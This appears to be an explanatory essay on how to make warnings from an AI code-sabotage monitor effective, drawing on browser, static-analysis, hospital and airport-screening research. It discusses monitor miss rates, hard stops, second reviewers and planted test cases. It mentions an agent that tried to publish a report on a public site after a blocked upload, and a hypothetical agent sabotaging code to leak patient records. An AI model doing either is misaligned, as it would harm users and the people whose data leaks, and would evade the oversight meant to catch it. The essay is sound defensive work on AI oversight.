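New wording ended the complaints about "%s" at Google but made little difference in Chrome. One likely reason is that Chrome users made half of their decisions within 2.1 seconds, too quickly to take in much text, while the developers at Google were already examining their code and could use a new fact about it immediately. Code reviewers are more like the developers, except when they are rushing through a queue.

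Felt and colleagues did not know which warnings in their experiment concerned real attacks, so their results can't show whether people made better decisions. They counted it as a success when people left the site. The equivalent in code review would be a layout that persuades reviewers to reject flagged changes, most of which would be harmless. In the earlier example, rejecting a harmless change costs $500 and checking it costs $25.

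The prominent button on a code warning should therefore open the flagged lines. The option to merge anyway should stay visible, because Felt and colleagues worried that some people would miss a hidden option and switch browsers to get past the warning. A frustrated developer might likewise look for a way around the monitor.

### Keeping the warning noticeable

Changing a warning's appearance slows habituation, as Vance and colleagues found in their three-week app store experiment. The screen that kept changing had 16 designs. In the researchers' statistical model, each further varying screen cut the odds of a correct rejection by about 1.2%, less than half the drop for the constant screen. Starting from odds of 8 to 1, 70 varying screens would leave

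8 × 0.988⁷⁰ ≈ 3.4

or 3.4 to 1, which is a rejection rate of about 77%. Variation therefore slowed the decline without stopping it.

Chrome's new warning always looked the same, yet people heeded it about as often several months after its release (61%) as they did right after it (62%). Frequency probably explains the difference between Chrome users and the students. Most Chrome users saw at most one such warning a month, while the students saw nearly five screens a day.

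A code monitor could resemble either case. Suppose a developer reviews 44 changes a month and auto mode's error rates for single actions apply to whole changes. The full system would raise a false warning about once every six months, too rarely for the reviewer to get used to it. The quick pass alone would raise nearly four a month, and a monitor that flagged a fifth of all changes would raise about nine. Varying the warning's design is worth considering mainly for monitors that warn often. It has drawbacks, because it also makes false alarms harder to ignore, and a reviewer may not recognise a warning that looks different each time.

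For a monitor that seldom warns, the other tools' daily comments are the bigger problem. In *The Fog of Warnings*, habituation to routine messages carried over most clearly to a security message that resembled them. A sabotage warning should therefore have a format that no spelling or style checker uses. Felt and colleagues similarly reserved red backgrounds for malware and phishing warnings. Those warnings were right more often than warnings that a connection was not private, and they did not want people to confuse the two.

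### Warning during review

Facebook found that developers could act on the same bug reports or ignore them depending on when they received them. *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* (2019) describes Infer, a static analysis tool that the company first ran every night on all the code for its Android app. The Infer team chose 20 to 30 issues and assigned them to the developers best placed to fix them. The developers fixed almost none, although the team believed fewer than 20% of the reports were false. The team then had Infer comment on new changes during code review, and developers fixed more than 70% of the issues it reported.

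Developers gave two reasons. To deal with a report from the nightly run, they had to put aside their current problem and recall another, whereas during review they already had the code in mind. A comment on their own new change was also much more likely to be relevant to them than one about a fault in the existing code.

Google had a similar experience with FindBugs, an earlier tool whose nightly results went to a web page developers seldom visited. During a company-wide effort in 2009, engineers examined 3,954 of its warnings and filed bug reports for 44%, but fixed only 16%. Many of the faults were real but not important enough to repair. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* mentions a "survivor effect", in which testing and review have already caught the worst faults by the time code enters the codebase.

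This effect may also explain part of the improvement at Facebook, since the nightly reports covered old code and the later ones covered new code. The nightly trial was also very small. Still, both companies' experience supports warning during review, and that advice is easy to follow.

The survivor effect, by which an old bug that nobody has noticed is probably minor, doesn't apply to sabotage. A change that has been copying patient records unnoticed for a year is worse than one that started yesterday. If a monitor finds harm in merged code, the finding should not go into a list of old bugs that developers have learned to postpone.

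A warning during review also has to arrive before the reviewer decides. Facebook aimed for Infer to finish within 15 to 20 minutes, because a comment that took an hour or more could come too late. At Beko, Cihan and colleagues found that developers had closed some pull requests before the AI review tool commented on them. Coding agents make this problem worse if developers merge the agents' small changes within minutes. The monitor has to finish before the pull request opens, or the merge has to wait for the monitor.

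Developers don't always act on a well-timed warning. AI review tools now routinely comment during review, but only about half of the comments from OpenAI's tool led to a code change. *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (August 2025) reported that little was known about whether developers act on such comments. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (2026), which covers 54,713 comments by AI agents in 341 projects, calls developers' responses "underexplored".

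Some of the available figures measure how often authors used an AI-written fix, not how often they believed the comment. With MetaMateCR, authors accepted 21.2% of the AI-written corrections they saw. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* reports that authors at Google addressed 7.5% of all reviewer comments by applying an edit that an AI model had suggested. In both cases, an author could agree with a comment and still prefer to write the fix personally.

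### Using developers' complaints

Google also disables checks that developers dislike. Each automatic comment in its review system has a "Not useful" button, and a click sends a bug report to the team responsible for the check. If such clicks exceed 10%, Google turns the check off until the team improves it. In January 2018, developers clicked "Not useful" about 250 times a day, while reviewers clicked "Please fix" more than 5,000 times.

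The limit applies to Google's "effective false positives", which are warnings after which the developer took no positive action. A correct warning therefore counts as false if the developer doesn't understand it. This is sensible for ordinary bugs, since a warning that nobody acts on does no good, and Google discovered the problem with "%s" through the button.

A monitor for rare sabotage could hardly meet the 10% limit. If 1 change in 1,000 were harmful and the monitor caught 83% of these, it could flag only about 1 in 11,000 harmless changes and stay within the limit. Facebook made an exception for security and privacy checks, accepting more false alarms from them than from other checks.

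The rule could also switch off a monitor because reviewers wrongly dismissed its correct warnings. If the clinic reviewer clicked "Not useful", the company would count that click against the monitor while the clinic's records were being sent out. Complaints are still a good guide to which warnings need clearer wording. But before a company disables a check, someone other than the original reviewers should investigate a sample of the warnings they dismissed.

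### Rewriting a vague warning

Suppose that the monitor posts this comment on the clinic change:

> Security notice: unexpected outbound request. Risk: high. [Dismiss]

A better version might read:

> **This change sends patient records outside the company**
>
> **Found in the code:** Lines 212–218 send a copy of each downloaded appointment history to an outside address that appears nowhere else in the project.
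>
> **Not known:** Whether the company has approved this recipient. The task asks only for a download for the patient.
>
> **To check (about a minute):** Read the seven lines, then look for the address in the approved supplier list. The project's tests do not cover where records go.
>
> **If the address is not listed:** Do not merge. Contact the security team.
>
> [Show the lines]  Merge anyway

Each alteration has a reason:

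- **The heading names the consequence.** A reviewer who gives the comment two seconds still learns that patient records are at stake, which "security notice" doesn't convey.
- **"Risk: high" is gone.** The label mixed likelihood with severity. The new text states the possible loss and separates what the monitor found from what it can't tell. If the recipient proves to be an approved supplier, the reviewer will still have received an accurate description of the code.
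- **The comment gives line numbers.** They spare the reviewer a search through eleven files, and they mark the lines that decide the question.
- **The comment compares the code with the task.** The suspicion rests on this mismatch, just as the Google warning rested on the fact that the function accepted only "%s".
- **The check uses independent evidence.** The agent didn't write the supplier list, so the list can contradict the agent's explanation. The sentence about tests is there because rerunning them is the easiest check to make and can't settle the matter.
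- **The comment recommends an action.** A reviewer who finds that the address isn't listed knows what to do next and whom to contact.
- **The main button opens the evidence.** "Dismiss" invited the reviewer to clear the comment away unread. "Merge anyway" is still available, but it describes what the reviewer is choosing to do.

The wording is an untested proposal, and it takes perhaps half a minute to read. That is reasonable for a warning that a reviewer sees twice a year, but if a monitor posted ten a day, reviewers would soon start skimming them. The one-minute check also depends on an accurate supplier list. If nobody keeps the list up to date, the reviewer will have to ask around, and the check may take 15 minutes again.

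## Hard stops, second reviewers and planted test cases

Even with a clear warning and a one-minute check, a reviewer can still click "Merge anyway". A company can also change the process around the warning so that mistaken clicks do less damage and the company finds out how often they happen.

### Blocking the merge

A hard stop is a warning that blocks an action until someone with authority lifts it. With a hard stop, the clinic change would wait until someone such as a member of the security team had looked at it.

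Web browsers have for years used a weaker form of hard stop, a page that blocks a dangerous site but lets the user continue. Egelman and colleagues compared two of these warnings, one in Firefox and one in Internet Explorer, with a small box in Internet Explorer that offered no choices.

| Warning | Participants | Entered personal information on a fake site |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox, blocking | 20 | 0 |
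| Internet Explorer, blocking | 20 | 9 |
| Internet Explorer, small box | 10 | 9 |
| None | 10 | 9 |

The small box was no better than no warning. It could take five seconds to appear, and anyone who had started typing by then closed it by accident. The gap between the two blocking warnings is more surprising. Half of the people who saw Internet Explorer's version said they recognised it, compared with a fifth for Firefox, probably because Internet Explorer showed a similar page for minor problems with a site's security certificate. One person who continued reasoned that a page offering a way through "couldn't be that bad". But participants used the browser they already had, so Internet Explorer and Firefox users may have differed in other ways. Internet Explorer users with more technical experience tended to ignore the warnings more often, which is a bad sign for code review.

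Egelman and colleagues recommend designing warnings to "fail safely", so that they protect even people who don't read them. Internet Explorer's blocking page protected two people who closed it unread, thought the site was broken, and tried the link in the email again four or five times. A pull request fails safely if it stays unmerged when nobody reads the warning, which won't happen if the company merges changes automatically once the tests pass.

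Blocking pages also stop most people outside the laboratory. In 2013, Akhawe and Felt reported on more than 25 million browser warnings in everyday use. Users continued past a tenth of Firefox's malware and phishing warnings and a quarter of Chrome's.

### When a hard stop delays something urgent

A trial in Philadelphia hospitals found that blocking risky drug orders had both a large benefit and a serious side effect. Brian Strom and colleagues studied orders that would give a patient both warfarin, which prevents blood clots, and a common antibiotic, a combination that makes dangerous bleeding much more likely. They tested what Penn Medicine calls a "nearly hard stop", which blocked the order unless the clinician certified, by a deliberately inconvenient method, that the patient needed both drugs. They randomly assigned nearly 2,000 clinicians to this system or to the hospitals' existing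 one, which relied on pharmacists to intervene.

Clinicians who received the near-hard stop dropped the order after 57.2% of alerts, compared with 13.5% in the other group. The researchers counted an order as dropped if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes, so the figures measure compliance with the alerts but not whether each decision was right for the patient.

The university's ethics board at first rejected the trial because the near-hard stop seemed so certain to work that withholding it from the comparison group would be unethical. Six months into the trial, the board ended it because four patients in the near-hard-stop group had gone without a drug they needed. International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment* reports delays of up to three days, though no patient came to harm.

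The Philadelphia alert concerned one of the few drug interactions that Strom considered clearly important, and some patients still needed both drugs. A sabotage monitor would be wrong far more often. A false alarm that held back an urgent repair while the clinics' booking system was down would be the equivalent of a delayed treatment.

Hard stops in medicine have nevertheless done well overall. TechTarget summarises a review in which 11 of 15 studies found that clinicians delivered better care. Only half of the studies that examined patients' health found a benefit, which suggests that changing what clinicians do is easier than improving their patients' health.

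For code, the comparison is between the cost of the false stops and the loss that a correct stop prevents. Blocking pays when

false stops for each correct stop × cost of a false stop < loss prevented by a correct stop

If 1 change in 10,000 is harmful, a monitor with the error rates of Claude Code's auto mode would stop about 48 harmless changes for each harmful one. If each false stop causes $500 of delay, the 48 would cost about $24,000, far less than the $1 million clinic leak. If only 1 change in 100,000 were harmful and the company blocked everything that auto mode's quick pass flagged, it would make about 9,100 false stops for each correct one. These would cost more than $4.5 million, so the company would do better to post those warnings without blocking the changes.

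The calculation makes hard stops look better than they are in two ways. It treats every delay as costing $500, when holding back one repair during an outage could cost a hundred times that. It also assumes that whoever lifts the stop looks at the code first, but in the Philadelphia trial clinicians overrode more than 40% of the near-hard stops. If the developer who set the agent's task can lift the stop alone, the stop only adds a delay to the "Merge anyway" button. Somebody else should have that authority, and the company needs to have such a person available at night and on weekends. Otherwise developers will ask for a way around the stop and probably get one.

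### Sending the agent back to try again

When auto mode refuses an action, the agent receives the reason and is told not to work around the block. It then looks for another approach, which avoids most of these delays. In one case Anthropic describes, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode blocked the attempt and prompted the user to decide what to do next.

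After auto mode refuses three actions in a row or twenty in a session, the user goes back to approving each action. If the agent is running unattended, the system ends the session instead. Anthropic calls this a backstop against an agent that keeps trying to do something the user wouldn't want.

Some limit is necessary because every new attempt gives the classifier another chance to make a mistake. If it misses 17% of dangerous actions and its errors are independent, the chance that it misses at least one of three is 43% (1 − 0.83³). The real figure is probably lower, because most of the misses Anthropic examined came from misinterpreting what the user had agreed to, and a classifier that interprets this correctly the first time will probably do so again.

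A person who takes over after three refusals has more reason to be suspicious than Anthropic's paid testers had when they approved most of the dangerous commands. But that person may not have followed the session and will have to work out what the agent was trying to do. The fallback also returns them to ordinary permission prompts, which are easy to approve without reading.

The number of refusals is a poor measure of how much harm auto mode prevents. At the payroll company Gusto, about 10% of sessions included a refusal, which Anthropic presents as evidence that the classifier is useful. But with a false alarm rate of 0.4%, about 10% of harmless sessions would also include a refusal if each had 26 classified actions (1 − 0.996²⁶ ≈ 10%). Gusto would need to examine a sample of the refusals to estimate how many were justified.

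The main advantage of automatic blocking is that it doesn't depend on anyone believing a warning. Auto mode would block about 83% of dangerous actions. If it only sent warnings, reviewers would stop about 14%, assuming that 1 action in 1,000 was dangerous and that reviewers acted on warnings only as often as the warnings were correct. But users who no longer see permission prompts are unlikely to notice the 17% of dangerous actions that auto mode misses.

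Anthropic has tried to reduce these misses by giving the classifier more information about the environment it is protecting. After this change, the classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% on artificial attacks that Apollo Research, an AI safety company, used to test auto mode. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. It has also made some refusals absolute. The classifier should never approve sending a company's code or secrets outside the company, so a user who wants to do so must leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

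That rule covers only what the agent does while it works. The clinic's download function sends nothing until patients use it, so a monitor that reads the finished change would have to stop it. The monitor could also return flagged changes to the agent before any person sees them, which would be the easiest way to fix an honest mistake. But if the agent had meant to sabotage the code, the reviewer would receive a clean pull request and never learn of the attempt. The company should therefore keep the refused versions and have someone read them.

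### Adding a second reviewer

A company can instead require two people to approve a flagged change before anyone merges it. If two reviewers each independently dismiss half of all correct warnings, both will dismiss the same warning only a quarter of the time. In practice, second checkers often help much less than this.

A second crew member was one of the remedies for automation bias that Skitka tested without success. The experiment compared 48 pairs with 48 people working alone. In each pair, one student steered and pressed the buttons, while the other helped watch the instruments and did multiplication problems. Both knew they were responsible for monitoring. Across all conditions, participants followed an average of 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. If the two members of a pair had checked independently, and either could have stopped a mistake, the average for pairs would have been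 about 1.8 (6 × 0.54²).

Skitka, Mosier and colleagues published the experiment in 2000 and reported that pairs were also just as likely as individuals to miss events that the aid failed to announce. A companion study of professional pilots found automation bias in two-person crews too, but it included no pilots flying alone for comparison.

One likely reason is social loafing, in which people make less effort when they share responsibility. In *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), people checked an automated system alone or with a partner while doing other tasks. Those who worked with a partner and expected feedback only on the team's result made fewer cross-checks and found 25% fewer failures than people working alone. Together, two such partners did no better than one person. When partners expected feedback on their own performance, each did about as well as a person working alone,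 and the team found more failures than one person did.

A second check can also fail because the first checker has told the second one their answer. Many children's hospitals require two nurses to check a dose before giving it. For *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2020), observers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses. Hospital rules required a double-check for 3,563 of these, and the nurses nearly always did it. But only 36 of the checks (1%) were independent. In 92.5% of cases, the first nurse had shared information that could influence the second, which the researchers call a primed check.

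Double-checking made no significant difference to the number of errors when the rules required it, but errors were less common when nurses chose to do it. Nurses may have paid more attention when the check was their own idea, or those who volunteered may have been more careful anyway. The study included only 36 independent checks, too few to show how well independent checking works. The usual kind took an average of 6.4 minutes per check, or 107 hours for every 1,000 doses.

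Nurses sometimes see the second signature as a formality. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety* quotes one who saw no need to repeat the process for an unchanged dose: "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today". A developer who has approved the same agent's work all week could easily reason the same way.

*Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* explains that an independent check requires the second nurse to work from the original order and the prepared medicine, and to look at the first nurse's check only after finishing. For the clinic change, the second reviewer would start from the developer's original request and the flagged lines, without seeing the first reviewer's decision. Each reviewer would record a decision under their own name.

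Even then, two reviewers may fail for the same reason. If each dismisses a share m of correct warnings, and the correlation between their mistakes is r, then

share that both dismiss = m² + r × m × (1 − m)

If each reviewer dismisses 50% of correct warnings (m = 50%), the share that both dismiss is 25% when their mistakes are unrelated (r = 0) and 40% when r is 0.6. If they always make the same mistakes (r = 1), the share is 50% and the second reviewer adds nothing. Two developers from the same team, who know the same agent and have seen the same false alarms, are likely to make related mistakes. Someone who manages the company's suppliers would probably make different ones.

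To save time, a company might ask for a second opinion only when the first reviewer wants to merge despite the warning. But then the second reviewer can infer the first one's verdict from the request, and is primed by it before starting. The company could avoid this by also sending the second reviewer some of the changes that the first one rejected, in the same format. This takes extra time, but it also lets the company see how often reviewers reject harmless changes.

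Requiring both reviewers to approve delays more harmless changes. If each reviewer wrongly rejects 10% of harmless flagged changes, and their errors are independent, the pair will hold up 19% of such changes. When most warnings are false, nearly all of the extra delays affect harmless changes.

### Planting test cases

Airports use threat image projection to keep staff looking for weapons that hardly ever appear. The system adds pre-recorded pictures of guns, knives or bombs to the X-ray images of real passengers' bags, and the officer then learns whether they found the fake threat. Many countries require the system. Under EU rules, officers at many airports who find too few of the fake threats must retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

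A company could similarly plant changes that look harmful and carry a correct warning. Suppose that reviewers receive 100 warnings, of which one is true. If the company adds 20 planted cases, the share of warnings worth acting on rises from 1% to

(1 + 20) ÷ (100 + 20) = 17.5%

Planted cases slightly lower the share of warnings about real harm, from 1% to 0.8%, so a reviewer has no more reason to think that patient records are in danger. But a careful check finds something more often. In Manzey and colleagues' experiments, students who could check an alarm in eight seconds still usually did so when only 10% of alarms were true, unless they had an extra task. For half of all warnings to lead to a find, there would have to be 98 planted cases, nearly as many as the ordinary warnings.

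*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* tested planted targets on students who searched for a letter among similar shapes. Only one ordinary display in ten contained the letter. The experiment mixed 250 ordinary displays with 50 extra ones that all contained the letter, and gave feedback after each extra one. The extra displays helped students find the letter more often in the ordinary ones, with no increase in false alarms. The benefit seemed to come from making the letter feel more common, not from the feedback alone.

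*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* also reports two limits on what planted targets can do. When students searched for two different letters and the planted displays contained only one of them, they got better at finding that letter but not the other. A company that always plants changes that leak data may therefore improve its reviewers' response only to leaks. Eye tracking also showed that planted targets helped people look in the right place but did not significantly reduce how often they looked straight at a target and failed to recognise it. A good warning already directs reviewers to the right lines, so planted cases might add little at that step, but they could still give reviewers a reason to open the warning.

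### Realism, cost and resentment

Planted cases work only if reviewers can't tell them from real ones. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, had 51 airport officers rate 600 of the doctored images. The officers judged 34% unrealistic because the fake object sat at an impossible angle, passed through something else, or was somewhere no attacker would have put it. The share was much higher for loose items in a tray (65%) than for closed bags (8%).

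At the airport that supplied the images, officers found 88% of the fake threats. Riz à Porta and colleagues expect this figure to overstate how many real threats officers would find, because unrealistic images are easier to spot. The scores are more useful for comparing officers, since those who find more fake threats also do better in certification tests. A planted code change could be just as easy to spot if it came from an unfamiliar account or had nothing to do with the team's current work. Reviewers would then learn to recognise the tests and could go on dismissing everything else.

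Companies also test employees with simulated phishing emails, and the results depend heavily on the email. Egelman and colleagues sent such emails to study browser warnings, and participants clicked the links in 94 of the 106 (89%) that reached their inboxes. The researchers attributed this unusually high rate to timing, because each email imitated a shop from which the person had just bought something. In other studies, fewer people fell for less well-timed emails. A company that compares results from month to month therefore has to keep the tests about equally difficult.

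People don't learn much just from being caught out, either. When the researchers asked 25 of the participants where the fake links had come from, only three realised that the sender had no connection with the shops. Reviewers who dismiss a planted warning should immediately see the flagged lines again, with an explanation of what the code would have done.

Adding 20 planted cases to every 100 ordinary warnings takes up five hours of reviewers' time if each check lasts 15 minutes, or 20 minutes if each lasts one minute. Somebody also has to write convincing cases, and the security team must know about each one so that it doesn't start a real investigation.

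The company must also ensure that a planted case does no harm if a reviewer approves it. Anthropic's experiment with paid testers was a planted case, and approving the dangerous prompt did no damage. Similarly, the merge button on a planted pull request could end the test without merging anything.

Reviewers may resent the tests as traps, particularly if managers use the scores in appraisals. Telling everyone that tests take place, without saying when, would make them less of a trick. Riz à Porta and colleagues think officers would find their scores fairer and more motivating if fewer of the images looked fake. Publishing only team scores isn't a good way around the resentment, because people in *Redundant Automation Monitoring* made less effort when they expected no individual feedback. Giving each reviewer private feedback is a reasonable compromise.

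A reviewer who suspects a warning is a test should still respond as if it were real. If "it's probably a test" becomes an accepted reason to click through, planted cases will give reviewers a new excuse to dismiss correct warnings.

### Measuring compliance

A company seldom finds out how reviewers respond to correct warnings, because real cases are rare and some of the merged ones never come to light. With planted cases, the right answer is known in advance. If reviewers heed 24 of 30 planted warnings, their measured compliance is

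24 ÷ 30 = 80%

With so few cases, the true rate could be quite different. A standard method for small samples, the Wilson interval, gives the 95% range as

(p + z² ÷ 2n ± z × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n + z² ÷ 4n²)) ÷ (1 + z² ÷ n)

where p is the measured rate, n the number of cases and z is 1.96. For 24 out of 30, the range is about 63% to 90%. If the monitor catches 83% of harmful changes, the monitor and reviewers together would stop about 66% of them (0.83 × 0.80), but anything from 52% to 75% would fit the same test results.

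The range assumes that the 30 results are independent. If five reviewers handled six cases each, and one dismissed all six while the other four dismissed none, the team would also score 80%, but only one person would be ignoring the warnings. Many students in Manzey and colleagues' first experiment followed such all-or-nothing policies, so the company should look at individual results before it redesigns the warning for everyone.

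Thirty planted cases can show that compliance is very low, but they are too few to detect a modest improvement. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in compliance from 80% to 90%, a company would need about 200 planted cases before the change and 200 after it. About 40 in each period would be enough to detect a rise from 50% to 80%. At 20 planted cases per 100 warnings, a company whose monitor raises 12 warnings a day would have 30 results in less than three weeks. With a monitor that raises fewer than one warning a day, it would take about nine months.

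The company should space out the planted cases, because one could make reviewers unusually alert to the next. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, people similarly caught more hidden defects just after a visible failure.

The company should also count how often reviewers reject flagged changes that turn out to be harmless, because a reviewer who rejects every flagged change would score 100% on compliance. If reviewers heed 80% of planted warnings and reject 10% of the harmless flagged changes, they are distinguishing sabotaged code from harmless code. If they reject 80% of the harmless changes too, they are not using the evidence in the code.

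Some planted changes should carry no warning, so that the effect of the warnings can be measured. If reviewers reject 24 of 30 planted changes with a warning but only 6 of 30 similar ones without it, the warning would account for a gain of about 60 percentage points. If they reject 22 of 30 without it, the reviewers' own reading accounts for most of the rejections, and a monitor that warns less often might work almost as well.

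When a reviewer dismisses a warning, the company can record whether they opened the flagged lines and how long they spent there, then ask them about the decision the same day. A reviewer who never opened the lines may need a more noticeable warning or a hard stop. One who traced the records to the outside address but thought it belonged to a supplier needs a better supplier list.
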